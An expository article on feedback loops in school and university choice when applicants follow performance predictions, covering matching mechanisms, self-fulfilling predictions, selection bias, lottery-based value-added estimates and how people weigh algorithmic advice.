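# Feedback loops when applicants choose institutions by predicted performance

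## The cycle from past results to predictions to choices

Most people choose a school, a university or a first employer only once, and they know little about the options. The institutions take in new people every year and produce new results, such as test scores, degrees and hires who stayed. Software can use those results to predict how well each new applicant would do at each institution. Applicants who follow the predictions end up in different places than they would have picked alone. Their results are then added to the data used for the next predictions. Research on this feedback loop draws on machine learning, the economics of matching markets (where places are scarce and prices do not settle who gets them, as in school admission) and older sociological work on self-fulfilling predictions.

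Two papers by a group in Zürich and Buffalo give the most detailed formal account of this cycle. *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation* (Ionescu, Du and colleagues, 2021) simulates markets of two or ten schools over 100 yearly rounds. *Strategic Behavior in Two-sided Matching Markets with Recommendation-enhanced Preference-formation* (Ionescu, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves results for a simplified market with two schools. Both papers split each year into a modelling phase, a matching phase and an interacting phase. Institutions return every year, while each applicant takes part only once.

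A small example, adapted from theirs, shows the whole cycle. Schools A and B have one place each, and every year there are two new applicants, one who does well with little help and one who needs a lot. The second kind of student scores about 100 on a state test with extra preparation and about 80 without it. The last such student at A got the preparation and scored 100, while the last one at B didn't and scored 80.

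### From the record to a prediction

The record H lists the applicant x, institution y, year and result of every past placement. A model fitted to this record computes h(x, y), the predicted performance of any new applicant x at any institution y. The 2021 simulation uses a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the results of the past students at each school whose entry levels were closest to the applicant's. The simpler two-school model uses only the latest result of a student of the same kind at each school, so this year's applicant who needs help sees 100 for A and 80 for B.

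The recommendation's accuracy, α, is the probability that the recommended ranking agrees with the latest recorded results. At α = 0.5, the recommendation is random. Because α measures only agreement with those results, a system with α = 1 will still rank B below A if B's last student scored 80 because of a long illness.

The predictions can also come from a guidance counsellor who remembers how former students did, as Ionescu and colleagues point out in the supplement to the 2023 paper, or from an AI chatbot that draws on such results. The researchers expect that switching from counsellors to algorithms would strengthen the loop, because earlier research found that algorithms predict more accurately than people and, in some settings, are trusted more.

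Predicted performance differs from predicted admission, which many applicants also see. In New York City, eighth-graders rank programs from a list of more than 900, and since the 2024–25 cycle the city has shown every applicant a personal estimate of their chance of an offer from each program, according to *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026). That chance depends on who else applies, while predicted performance depends on what happened to earlier students after they arrived. A student can therefore have an excellent chance of an offer from a program where similar students have done badly.

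### From the prediction to a place

Applicants also have their own observation of each school: its reputation, a visit, what a cousin said. Suppose the applicant who needs help thinks A and B equally good, worth 80 each, and then sees the predictions of 100 and 80. If the applicant simply averages the two sources, A comes out at 90 and B at 80, and A goes to the top of the list. The general rule in the 2021 simulation is a weighted sum,

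w′(y) = θ · h(x, y) + (1 − θ) · w(y),

where w(y) is the applicant's own valuation of institution y, w′(y) is the valuation after seeing the prediction, and θ is trust, the weight on the prediction. Averaging means θ = 0.5. In the 2023 model θ is a probability instead: with probability θ the applicant adopts the recommended ranking whole, and otherwise keeps a ranking that is a coin toss between the schools.

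Zero trust (θ = 0) removes the feedback loop in the 2023 model, but in the 2021 simulation a less precise loop remains through the school's reputation. In that simulation, an applicant's own observation of a school is its students' average result from the year before. An applicant with θ = 0 therefore still follows past results, but uses the school's overall average instead of the results of similar students.

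An applicant's ranking does not by itself determine where they are placed. Many cities collect everyone's rankings and use a fixed procedure to assign places, and three such procedures recur in this literature.

Random serial dictatorship puts the applicants in a random order. Each in turn gets the highest school on their list that still has room.

The Boston mechanism works in rounds. In the first round, each school considers only the applicants who listed it first and permanently admits them in its order of priority until its places are full. Rejected applicants then go to their second choice, which may already be full. An applicant rejected by a popular first choice can also lose a place at their second choice to someone with lower priority there who listed it first. Families who understand this have a reason to rank schools tactically.

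Deferred acceptance also runs in rounds, but no acceptance is final until the end. A school holds its best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who apply to the next school on their lists. That school compares them with the applicants it already holds and may drop one of those to make room. Applicants can therefore list an ambitious first choice without hurting their chances at their second. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Boston's School Committee switched from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance in 2005, partly because policymakers thought the old rules favoured families with the time and knowledge to apply strategically.

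In practice, schools' priorities usually come from a lottery plus a few rules, such as preference for siblings, and barely reflect which students a school would like to teach. All three procedures also take the applicants' rankings as given. Predictions influence those rankings before the procedure runs, and the procedure then limits how much a changed ranking affects placements.

Random serial dictatorship shows the limit exactly. Take the applicant who needs help, for whom the record favours A, and ask how often this applicant lands at B. In half of all years the other applicant picks first. Both schools have served that kind of student equally well, so the pick is a coin toss, and the applicant who needs help gets whatever remains: B, half the time. In the other half of years the applicant who needs help picks first, and takes B in two cases only. Either the applicant follows a recommendation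 that has the record backwards, which has probability θ(1 − α), or the applicant ignores the recommendation and happens to like B, which has probability (1 − θ)/2. Put together, the chance of ending up at B is

1/2 − θ(2α − 1)/4.

This is one half with no trust or with a coin-toss recommendation. It falls only to one quarter with full trust and perfect accuracy, because half the time somebody else has already chosen. It is about 44% with moderate trust (θ = 0.5) and moderate accuracy (α = 0.75), so such a system changes placements little in a market this tight.

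### From the place to a new result

Once the applicants attend, their results depend partly on what the school does. In an example from Ionescu and colleagues, a school's payoff is the student's result, minus 5 if the school prepares the student. The student's result is 100 with preparation and 80 without, so the school gets 100 − 5 = 95 if it prepares the student and 80 if it doesn't. A school that considers only this year therefore prepares the student.

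But the result also enters the record, which affects who applies next year. The discount factor δ measures how much a school values next year's result relative to this year's. When δ = 0, only the current year counts, and when δ is near 1, next year's result counts almost as much as this year's. A school with a high δ may benefit from serving some students worse on purpose, so that later predictions lead similar students to apply elsewhere.

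If we ignore such calculations, A keeps its recommendation when it gets the next student who needs help and prepares that one too, because another 100 goes into the record. If A drops the preparation, an 80 goes in, the two schools tie, and A loses its advantage within a year. B's record would take longer to change. If B starts offering the same preparation as A, its old 80 still counts until another student who needs help goes there, and under full trust and perfect accuracy the chance of that is one in four each year.

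### Predictions that change what they predict

Sociologists had a name for part of this cycle long before anyone automated it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a false belief that provokes behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". His example is an invented bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton observed that the prophet will then cite the failure as proof of having been right.

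In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if the people involved think it merely reflected reality, when it actually helped to create it. He drops Merton's requirement that the belief start out false, because it is often unclear what was true before anyone acted. He instead requires that a different belief would have produced a different result. Here, the term has a wider meaning and covers any prediction that helps to bring about the result it predicts. If a prediction of 100 attracts better-prepared students to A, and A's scores stay high because of them, we cannot tell from the record alone whether A was already a good school or the prediction helped to make it one.

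A self-defeating prediction, the opposite of a self-fulfilling one, becomes false because people act on it. Merton mentioned this case only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of an app that predicts congestion on a road, which then stays clear because drivers avoid it.

Either kind can arise in several ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision feeds back into. The paper mostly considers decisions by a lender or a college about a person. Here applicants make many of the decisions, but three of the paper's five types still apply well.

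In a sampling loop, decisions change who enters the pool next time. For example, if a college admits few members of a group, others in that group may get discouraged and stop applying, and the group may eventually disappear from the applicant pool. Predictions of poor performance could likewise keep one kind of student from applying to a school.

In an outcome loop, the prediction changes the result before anyone measures it. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The loop can also make a prediction wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes some US school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating and spend extra on those with low chances. When the help works, pupils graduate despite the low prediction, as the districts intended.

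The third is the machine-learning model loop, in which decisions determine what data the model learns from. A hiring algorithm can learn only from the outcomes of people the firm hired. In the two-school market, every student produces a result, but only for the school they attended, so there is no record of how a student at A would have done at B.

These loops can run at the same time and cause different problems. Sampling and model loops can make the data unrepresentative of the people the predictions are for, while an outcome loop can make the recorded result a less accurate indicator of the quality it is meant to measure. The classification's other two types change a person's actual qualities or recorded attributes. They matter less here because an applicant who never returns does not carry those changes into a second prediction.

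### Early uses

The first school recommender of this kind appeared in 2008. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, pupils at US schools that missed their targets two years in a row had the right to transfer, but fewer than 6% of eligible pupils did. Wilson, Leland and colleagues (2008) held focus groups for *The Law of Choice and the Decision Not to Decide* and found that some parents did not know they had a choice, while others feared making the wrong one. The team built SmartChoice for the Charlotte-Mecklenburg district in North Carolina. It used data from about 74,000 pupils to estimate how much a given child's maths and reading scores would grow at each school, and it left out schools where the child seemed likely to do worse than at their current one. The team deliberately chose a modest label for the remaining schools, "schools to consider".

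The pilot had 54 participants, 50 of whom said they were satisfied or very satisfied. Of the first 20 whom the team reached afterwards, 60% had opted for a new school. This is far above the usual rate, but it is weak evidence of the predictions' own effect, because these parents had signed up for a study and attended sessions at a library, some with counselling. A few dozen families were also too few to shift a record of that size, so the feedback loop was present in the design but had hardly begun to operate. Ionescu and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it took about 15 years for anyone to notice the loop, though their own 2021 paper already describes it.

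In refugee placement, the predictions determine the locations' preferences rather than the refugees' choices. The model predicts, for instance, how likely a refugee is to find work within 90 days in each location. Ionescu and colleagues assume that the locations follow the predicted ranking completely, so trust, in the notation above, applies to the institutions and equals 1. There is still a feedback loop, because how a town's earlier arrivals fared in its job market helps determine whom it receives next.

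## What a prediction built from earlier applicants measures

In the 2021 simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour model averages the results of k similar past students at each school, drawn from a set number of recent years, and adds a random error. Changing k or the number of years can change which school ranks first.

### A prediction worked out by hand

Entry levels in the simulation are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and a student leaves with a result between their entry level and 5. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an applicant has entry level 2, and last year's students at two schools did as follows.

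| Entry level | Result at A | Result at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.8 |
| 1 | – | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5.0 | – |
| 4 | 5.0 | – |

With k = 1, the model uses only the student at each school who, like the applicant, entered at level 2. It predicts 4.0 at A and 4.4 at B, so B ranks first. With k = 3, it averages all three students at each school and predicts 4.7 at A and 4.0 at B. A now ranks first because its other students knew more when they arrived, even though it did less than B for the student who resembled the applicant.

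More years of data can fix this. Suppose the level-2 students of the two years before scored 4.2 and 4.1 at A, and 4.6 and 4.5 at B. With three years of data and k = 3, the model has three exact matches at each school, predicts 4.1 and 4.5, and ranks B first again. But older results may reflect teachers who have since left, and a school with few recent applicants may have no close match in any year.

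Ionescu and colleagues tried 1, 3 and 5 for both k and the number of past years, with defaults of k = 1 and three years. When there are as many places as students, each school takes 20 students a year. Three years of records then cover 60 past students per school at only six possible entry levels, so an exact match is usually available.

The random error depends on a noise setting. At the default of 0.01%, it is too small to matter. At 10%, each prediction can move by up to 0.5 in either direction, which is more than B's lead of 0.4. If the errors at the two schools are independent, A has the higher prediction about 18% of the time at 10% noise and about 38% of the time at 30% noise.

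Errors of this kind don't favour any school. Students in the simulation also differ only in entry level, which is in the record. So if two simulated schools show different results for students who entered at level 2, the schools must have treated them differently, but the same inference fails for real applicants.

### Who enrolled, and what the record leaves out

A Danish study gives an idea of how much a real record leaves out. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen et al., 2025) used earlier students' records to predict whether a student would complete a degree programme. Each model's score was the probability that it ranks a random student who finished above a random student who didn't, so random guessing would score 50%. Grade averages and the choice of programme gave 64.6%. More detailed grades raised this to between 67% and 70%,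 depending on the model. Even with family background and application details added, no model scored above 70.5%.

Only some of what remains is luck. Danish applicants are usually ranked by grades, but they can also ask to be assessed by people. Those admitted through this assessment are older, have lower grades and graduate more often. A model that matched them to other students by grades alone would attribute whatever made them persist to their programmes. Where people apply is related to how well they do. The best Danish model also used the list of programmes each student had applied to, which the researchers regard as a clue to ambition and perceived skill.

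The result is selection bias, a difference between institutions' recorded results that comes from who enrolled. We can write a student's result as a sum,

result of x at y = v(y) + s(x),

where v(y) is the value added by school y and s(x) is everything the student brings, such as ability, motivation and help at home. A school's average result is then v(y) plus the average s(x) of the students who enrolled there. Applicants take their own s(x) with them wherever they go, so only v(y) should affect their choice.

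Suppose 600 applicants with the same entry score of 60 apply to two schools, A and B, with 300 places each. Both schools add 20 points to a student's score. Half the applicants have private tutoring, which adds another 10 points at either school, but the record doesn't include tutoring. In the first year, 180 tutored applicants and 120 others go to A, and the rest go to B. The average result is 86 at A and 84 at B.

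Next year's applicants therefore see a prediction of 86 for A and 84 for B. Changing k doesn't help, because all the past students have the same entry score. The predictions are also wrong for every applicant, because an applicant without a tutor will score 80 at either school and one with a tutor will score 90.

Suppose tutored families look up predictions more often. In the second year 240 of them list A first, along with 120 of the other families, who choose as before. That makes 360 applicants for 300 places, and a lottery admits five out of six. A gets 200 tutored students and 100 others, and the averages move to 86.7 and 83.3. The gap has grown from 2 points to 3.3 without any change in teaching.

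The lottery limits how large the gap can get. Even if every tutored family lists A, untutored families who want A still win some of the places, so the gap stops at about 4.3 points. If A could choose its own students and took only tutored ones, the gap would reach 10 points.

The widening also depends on one group responding more than the other. If trust in the prediction had been equally high in both groups, and 240 applicants from each had listed A, the lottery would have admitted equal numbers from each group. Both schools would then have averaged 85, and the bias would have disappeared within a year. The harm in this example therefore comes from unequal trust in the prediction.

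### What admission lotteries reveal

If the record doesn't mention tutors, we can use admission lotteries to separate v(y) from s(x). When chance decides who gets a place, winners and losers are alike on average, including in how many have tutors, so if the winners later score higher, the schools caused the difference.

*Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to 27,864 Boston sixth-graders at 51 schools. Of these pupils, 8,718 had taken part in a lottery, and 28 schools had enough lottery participants to study. The paper tested value-added models, which compare schools after adjusting for pupils' earlier scores, background, absences and suspensions. These models use much more information than the nearest-neighbour predictor, but both compare students who looked alike on arrival.

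For each lottery, the researchers compared how much winning a place raised pupils' scores with how much the value-added model predicted it would. On average the model did well. Pupils gained 0.86 points for every point it predicted, or 0.95 with a version based on score growth. But results in individual lotteries differed from the predictions by more than chance could explain. Much of the success came from charter schools, which are publicly funded but exempt from most district rules. Without the charter lotteries, the figures dropped to 0.55 and 0.68. The models were therefore better at showing that charter schools raise scores than at ranking the other schools.

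The size of the bias depends heavily on which differences between pupils are adjusted for. Angrist and colleagues estimated that true value added in maths had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across Boston's schools, in units of the standard deviation of pupils' scores. The bias in raw school averages had a standard deviation of 0.50. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores and background reduced this to 0.18, which is almost as large as the variation in true value added.

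A single number, the reliability ratio, combines these quantities. It is the average difference in true value added between two schools whose measured values differ by one point:

reliability = (V + C) / (V + B + 2C),

where V is the variance of value added, B is the variance of the bias, and C is the covariance between them. For raw averages, reliability is 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It rises to 0.64 with the adjustment for earlier scores and to 0.75 with the growth version. C is slightly negative in Boston: among pupils with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, the stronger ones tended to go to schools with lower value added. The models therefore overrated weak schools and underrated strong ones.

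Applicants in the 2021 simulation combine two sources of information. The first is their own observation of last year's overall average, the kind of measure with a reliability of 0.08. The second is a prediction from students with similar entry levels, which is closer to the adjusted kind, though matching on one entry score surely removes less bias than Boston's long list of controls. If real applicants also judge schools by their averages, giving more weight to the prediction should usually improve their information, even though the prediction is biased.

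*Race and the Mismeasure of School Quality* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for ratings like those that US states publish. It covers middle schools in New York and Denver, where a central procedure assigns places and lotteries break many of the ties. The researchers used each applicant's list of schools and priorities to calculate the chance of a place at each school. Among applicants with the same chances, assignment is random. As a check, the researchers compared the earlier scores of pupils offered places at higher-rated and lower-rated schools. The scores were very different, but the difference nearly vanished once they adjusted for these chances.

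A rating based on the share of pupils who reach proficiency explained 5% of the variation in value added in New York and 22% in Denver. A rating based on pupils' yearly progress explained 57% in New York and 74% in Denver. Both ratings were higher at schools with more White pupils, but value added was not clearly related to race in either city (the Denver estimate is less precise). New York schools that select pupils by grades or test scores had lower value added than other schools with the same proficiency rating and racial make-up.

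The researchers therefore tried a simple correction. They subtracted the part of the progress rating that can be predicted from the share of White pupils, and accuracy rose slightly, to 60% in New York and 75% in Denver. If value added is in fact related to race, however, this correction could remove true information about the schools.

Lotteries don't directly cover unpopular schools, which don't need them. But some pupils who lose a lottery end up at those schools, so their scores still provide some evidence. In Boston, the researchers combined the lottery results with the ordinary value-added estimates, which reduced the typical error from about 0.17 to 0.14 standard deviations in the growth version. In later work on Denver and New York, *Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries*, Angrist, Hull and colleagues got reliable estimates by adjusting for each applicant's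 chances of assignment and earlier scores.

The Boston study and the 2024 ratings study both assume that a school adds the same amount for every student. If so, the difference v(A) − v(B) is the same for all applicants, a personal prediction has no advantage over one public list of schools, and any differences between two people's rankings come from noise or bias. Angrist and colleagues report little sign that school effects vary between pupils in these cities, but they warn that the assumption may fail where schools are more specialised. University programmes are an example, and the case for personal predictions is stronger there because, according to the Danish models, students are generally better suited to programmes within their chosen field.

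### Whether families follow value added or peers

Selection bias would do less damage if families could distinguish a school's effectiveness from the strength of its students. In *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?*, Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues (2017) tested for this ability using the choices of more than 250,000 applicants to New York City high schools. Applicants could list up to 12 programs, and more than 70% listed fewer, so most had no reason to misstate their preferences.

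The researchers used these lists to estimate how attractive each school was to different kinds of families. They separately estimated each school's effect on test scores, graduation and college attendance, and checked these estimates against lottery results where they could. They then split each school's average outcome into the school's own effect and peer quality, the part due to which students enrolled.

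Popular schools had stronger peers and larger effects. But between schools with equally strong peers, families showed no preference for the more effective one. This held for every group of pupils the researchers examined, whether effectiveness was measured by test scores or by later outcomes such as college attendance. Families also didn't favour schools that were especially good for children like their own. They did prefer safer schools and better-educated teachers, but accounting for this didn't change the main result.

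Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues point out that none of this makes the parents irrational. Parents may value strong classmates in themselves, or may treat them as a sign of teaching quality, which they can't observe. The city's school reports at the time, 2003 to 2007, gave exam performance but no measure of score growth. New York's data alone can't show how much of the pattern came from missing information.

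An experiment in Romania separates the two explanations better. Families there could have chosen schools with one standard deviation more value added than the ones they picked. *Why do households leave school value added "on the table"?* (Ainsworth, Dehejia and colleagues, 2022), a draft of the study, reports that families' beliefs explained less than a fifth of the variation in measured value added. The researchers then told randomly selected families the value added of local schools. According to the published version (Ainsworth, Dehejia and colleagues, 2023), the informed families chose schools with up to 0.2 standard deviations more value added.

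So information matters, but families also want other things. The published version estimates that fully correct beliefs would close at most a quarter of the gap. An earlier version, *Information, Preferences, and Household Demand for School Value Added* (Ainsworth, Dehejia and colleagues, 2020), found that wrong beliefs accounted for 18% of the unused value added among families of low-achieving children and 11% among families of high-achieving ones. The low achievers were the ones who moved to better schools because of the information, and the experiment seems to have changed what their families wanted as well as what they knew.

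The feedback loop depends largely on whether a prediction measures intake or value added. A prediction that mostly reflects intake directs applicants to schools that already have strong students, and many families prefer those schools anyway. A prediction of value added would sometimes direct applicants to other schools. The Romanian evidence suggests that some would follow it, but most of the gap would remain.

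### When a biased prediction still ranks schools well

Predictions can rank schools correctly even when they are all inaccurate. If every school's prediction is 6 points too high, the ranking and applicants' choices stay the same. If A's intake gives its prediction a 2-point advantage over B's, B still ranks first when its teaching is better by more than 2 points, and A wrongly ranks first only when B's teaching is better by less than that. The bias therefore matters most between schools of nearly equal quality, where a wrong choice also harms the applicant least.

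Angrist and colleagues used simulations based on their Boston estimates to measure the practical value of biased rankings. In the simulations, a district closes its lowest-ranked school and sends the pupils either to an average school or to one ranked in the top fifth. The table gives their average gain in standard deviations of test scores.

| Schools ranked by | Move to an average school | Move to a top-fifth school |
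|---|---|---|
| Raw average score | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Value-added model with earlier scores | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Value-added model of score growth | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Score growth combined with lotteries | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| True value added | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Ranking by score growth achieves about two-thirds of the possible gain, despite its bias, while ranking by raw averages achieves about a sixth. These simulations leave out the disruption of a closure and any effect of new classmates. The gain of 0.24 is an average over 500 simulated districts, and the gains from individual decisions vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.15.

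An applicant has a harder task than the district in this exercise. The district looks for an extreme case among dozens of schools, and an extreme score is likely to be at least partly accurate. An applicant may be choosing between two nearby schools whose predictions differ by a point or two, and a difference in intake alone could easily produce that gap.

A prediction can also become less useful as people use it. In the tutoring example, A's intake lead grew from 2 points to 3.3 in a year, so the prediction could hide a larger teaching advantage at B than before. The Boston figures describe the bias that arose from how families chose schools between 2006 and 2014. If some families start to follow a new prediction more than others do, the bias may grow and the old reliability figure may be too high. Districts that assign places by lottery can check this by comparing each year's lottery winners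 and losers.

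## How applicants weigh predictions against their own observations

A prediction changes the record only if applicants act on it. The 2021 simulation and the 2023 theorems both use θ for how strongly applicants act on predictions, but θ = 0.5 means something different in each.

### Trust as a weight and trust as a probability

In the simulation, θ is the weight an applicant gives the prediction, so at 0.5 they average the prediction with their own observation. In the theorems, θ is instead the probability that an applicant adopts the recommended ranking outright.

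The two versions differ when the predictions are close. Suppose an applicant's own impression puts B ahead by 4 points and the prediction puts A ahead by 1. An applicant who averages the two still ranks B first, because at θ = 0.5 the prediction changes the ranking only if its gap is larger than the applicant's own. For other values of θ, the predicted gap has to exceed (1 − θ)/θ times the applicant's own gap. An applicant in the theorems switches to A half the time, and would do so just as often if the prediction put A ahead by 40.

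The table applies this to a large group of applicants. Their own impressions favour neither school on average, and the gap between their ratings of A and B has a standard deviation of 10 points. Every applicant has θ = 0.5, and the recommended ranking always matches the record.

| Predicted lead of A | Rank A first, θ as a weight | Rank A first, θ as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 54% | 75% |
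| 5 points | 69% | 75% |
| 10 points | 84% | 75% |
| 20 points | 98% | 75% |

A small predicted gap has little effect when applicants give the prediction a weight alongside their own observations, but it matters as much as a large gap when they follow the ranking with a set probability. In the tutoring example, A led by 2 points only because of its intake. That lead would raise A's share from 50% to 58% with a weight and to 75% with a probability. In the theorems of Ionescu and colleagues, results lie between 0 and 1, and against a rival with 1, a school whose last result was 0.99 does as badly in the recommended ranking as one whose last result was 0.

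The simulation responds more abruptly than the middle column suggests. Ionescu and colleagues give every student nearly the same observation of a school, which is its average result from last year with 1% noise. Students with the same entry level also see nearly the same predictions. Once the combined gap between two schools is clearly larger than the noise, almost all of these students rank the same school first. Real applicants disagree more, which should make the response more gradual.

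Neither model lets trust vary between applicants or grow when earlier predictions turn out well.

### Trust, accuracy and scarce places

With one place at each school, the chance that the applicant who needs help ends up at B, the school with the worse record, is, from the earlier calculation,

1/2 − θ(2α − 1)/4.

With θ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, this is 42.5%. With full trust and perfect accuracy, it is still 25% because the other applicant sometimes picks first and takes A. If A had room for both applicants, the picking order would not matter, and these figures would fall to 35% and 0%.

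Trust and accuracy enter this formula only through the product θ(2α − 1). The product is 0.3 when applicants half-trust a recommendation (θ = 0.5) with α = 0.8, and also when they fully trust one (θ = 1) with α = 0.65. So we can't tell from placements alone whether applicants partly trust a good predictor or fully trust a mediocre one.

### How much weight the prediction deserves

Both models take θ as given. We can also ask what θ should be if the applicant wants the most accurate rating of each school. Let P be the typical error (standard deviation) of the prediction, O the typical error of the applicant's own observation, and r the correlation between the two errors. If neither source is too high or too low on average, the weight on the prediction that minimises the error is

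θ* = (O² − rPO) / (P² + O² − 2rPO),

and the error that remains is the square root of

P²O²(1 − r²) / (P² + O² − 2rPO).

If the errors are independent, r = 0 and the best weight on the prediction is O²/(P² + O²). For example, if the prediction is typically off by 4 points and the applicant's own observation by 6, the best weight is 0.69 and the combined rating is typically off by 3.33 points, less than either source alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises to 0.86 and the error to 3.93 points, so the applicant's own observation hardly helps.

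| Weight on the prediction | Error if independent | Error at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own observation only) | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.50 | 3.61 | 4.36 |
| 0.69 | 3.33 | 4.02 |
| 0.86 | 3.53 | 3.93 |
| 1 (prediction only) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

An applicant who wrongly assumes independence would give the prediction a weight of 0.69 and have an error of 4.02, slightly worse than if they had ignored their own observation. At a correlation of two-thirds, the best weight on the prediction reaches 1, so the applicant's own observation adds nothing.

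Suppose school A is truly 5 points better than school B, and errors are normally distributed and unrelated between the schools. An applicant picks A 72% of the time using only their own observation and 81% of the time using only the prediction. The best combination of the two raises this to 86% if the observation's errors are independent of the prediction's, but only to 82% if their correlation is 0.5.

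An applicant's own observation and the prediction are likely to have correlated errors because both come from the same record, and the simulation builds this correlation in. Suppose illness before last year's exam lowers every result at A by half a point. If the nearest past student is from last year, the prediction for A and last year's average both fall by half a point, and so does the combined score at every value of θ. The average does reduce the effect of one student's bad luck. If one of 20 students scores a point too low and is the nearest match, the prediction falls by 1 and the average by 0.05, so at θ = 0.5 the combined score falls by about half a point, compared with a whole point for the prediction alone.

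Outside the simulation, some of what applicants know is more independent of the records used to make the predictions. Applicants learn things on a visit that never reach those records. But a published league table overlaps with the records almost completely, and a cousin who attended the school may well be one of the students in them.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model the general effects of this overlap in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They split the benefit of an AI recommendation into what it adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for combining the two badly. They assume the person shows correlation neglect, treating the recommendation as independent even though it rests partly on the same evidence. If the overlap is low, the person still gains from any recommendation. If it is intermediate, the person's double counting of the shared evidence makes decisions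 worse unless the predictor is good enough to compensate. If it is high, the person would do better either to decide alone or to hand the decision over. Amin and colleagues also find that the overlap stays about the same as the AI improves, provided the AI draws on a fixed pool of sources. A better model fitted to published results would therefore still overlap with what applicants know if they already study those results.

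Some evidence suggests that even experts make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them information about the patient's context did. An early abstract of the paper, reproduced in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, attributes the lack of improvement to two errors: the radiologists put too little weight on the AI's predictions, and they ignored the correlation between those predictions and their own information. In the numerical example above, both errors make the weight on the prediction too low.

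### A constant weight is realistic and costly

The simulation gives each applicant one θ for all schools. This may be roughly how people behave. In an experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm, and for some products they knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weight every time. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they had none, which raised their errors by 20% to 61%.

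School applicants may also know why a prediction is off, perhaps because they have a tutor who isn't in the record or because illness explains a bad entry score. They should adjust the prediction, while another applicant with the same entry score has no such reason to. The best weight on the prediction also depends on how well the applicant knows the school. Suppose an applicant's own rating is off by 3 points for a school they know well and by 12 for one they have only heard of, while the prediction is off by 4 for both. If the errors are independent, the best weights on the prediction are 0.36 and 0.90, so no single θ is right for both schools.

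In the forecasting task, telling participants which features the algorithm used cut errors by 25%, even though they still could not see how it worked. A further intervention encouraged them to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only when their private information gave them reason to, and it cut errors by 34%. A school recommender could apply the first intervention with a line saying that its prediction uses entry scores and nothing about tutoring or health.

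### How far people follow advice

Older research describes two apparently opposite responses to algorithmic advice. Algorithm aversion, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) summarises it, means that people rely less on an algorithm after they see it make mistakes. Algorithm appreciation, a term from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), means that people prefer algorithmic advice under some conditions. The 2019 paper also describes earlier experiments on logic problems, in which participants agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human, even after they saw the system err. People also resist algorithms less when they keep some control over the final decision, as school applicants always do because they write their own lists.

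Labelling advice as human or AI may matter less than either term suggests. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines data from a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which participants stated a belief before and after receiving advice with one of these labels. The two labels produced similar changes in belief. In the paper's own experiment, however, men changed their beliefs more than women, on average, when an AI recommendation contradicted an extreme opinion. Such differences could affect the record, because unequal trust between groups with different results widened the gap in the tutoring example.

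The best recent measurement of how much people respond to advice comes from pensions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio, chosen at random, and could revise their own. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as they would have if everyone had copied the advice.

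This figure combines two kinds of behaviour. About a fifth of participants changed nothing. Of the 81% who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation, going about half of the way. A fixed θ describes neither group well. Treating it as a weight doesn't account for the people who ignored the advice, and treating it as a probability doesn't account for the majority who compromised. A mixture with θ = 0 for one applicant in five and about 0.5 for the rest would fit better.

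If we take 37% as a weight and apply it to the earlier example, the combined error is 4.06 with independent errors and 4.70 at a correlation of 0.5. Both are well below the applicant's unaided error of 6, but the first is slightly worse than accepting the prediction outright and the second is clearly worse. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the employees had made up their first portfolio minutes earlier from a table of returns, and a family that has talked about schools for a year may hold its opinion more firmly.

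Adding a short rationale to the recommendation made no detectable difference. Participants who wrongly thought their own portfolio was better than the recommended one in every respect revised just as much as others, but less of the change went in the direction of the advice. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) find something similar in fact-checking, where people respond too little to AI predictions mainly because they overrate the precision of their own judgement, and less because they distrust the AI. If that holds for applicants, publishing a predictor's accuracy may raise θ less than showing families how unreliable a school visit is.

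### Students who see their predicted grades

Predicted grades are closer to our subject. At a university in Ecuador, Méndez, Galárraga and Chiluiza (2021) tested a tool that predicts a student's grade in each course, described in *Showing Academic Performance Predictions during Term Planning*. The choice is between courses instead of institutions, but in both cases the prediction estimates how well a similar student would do there.

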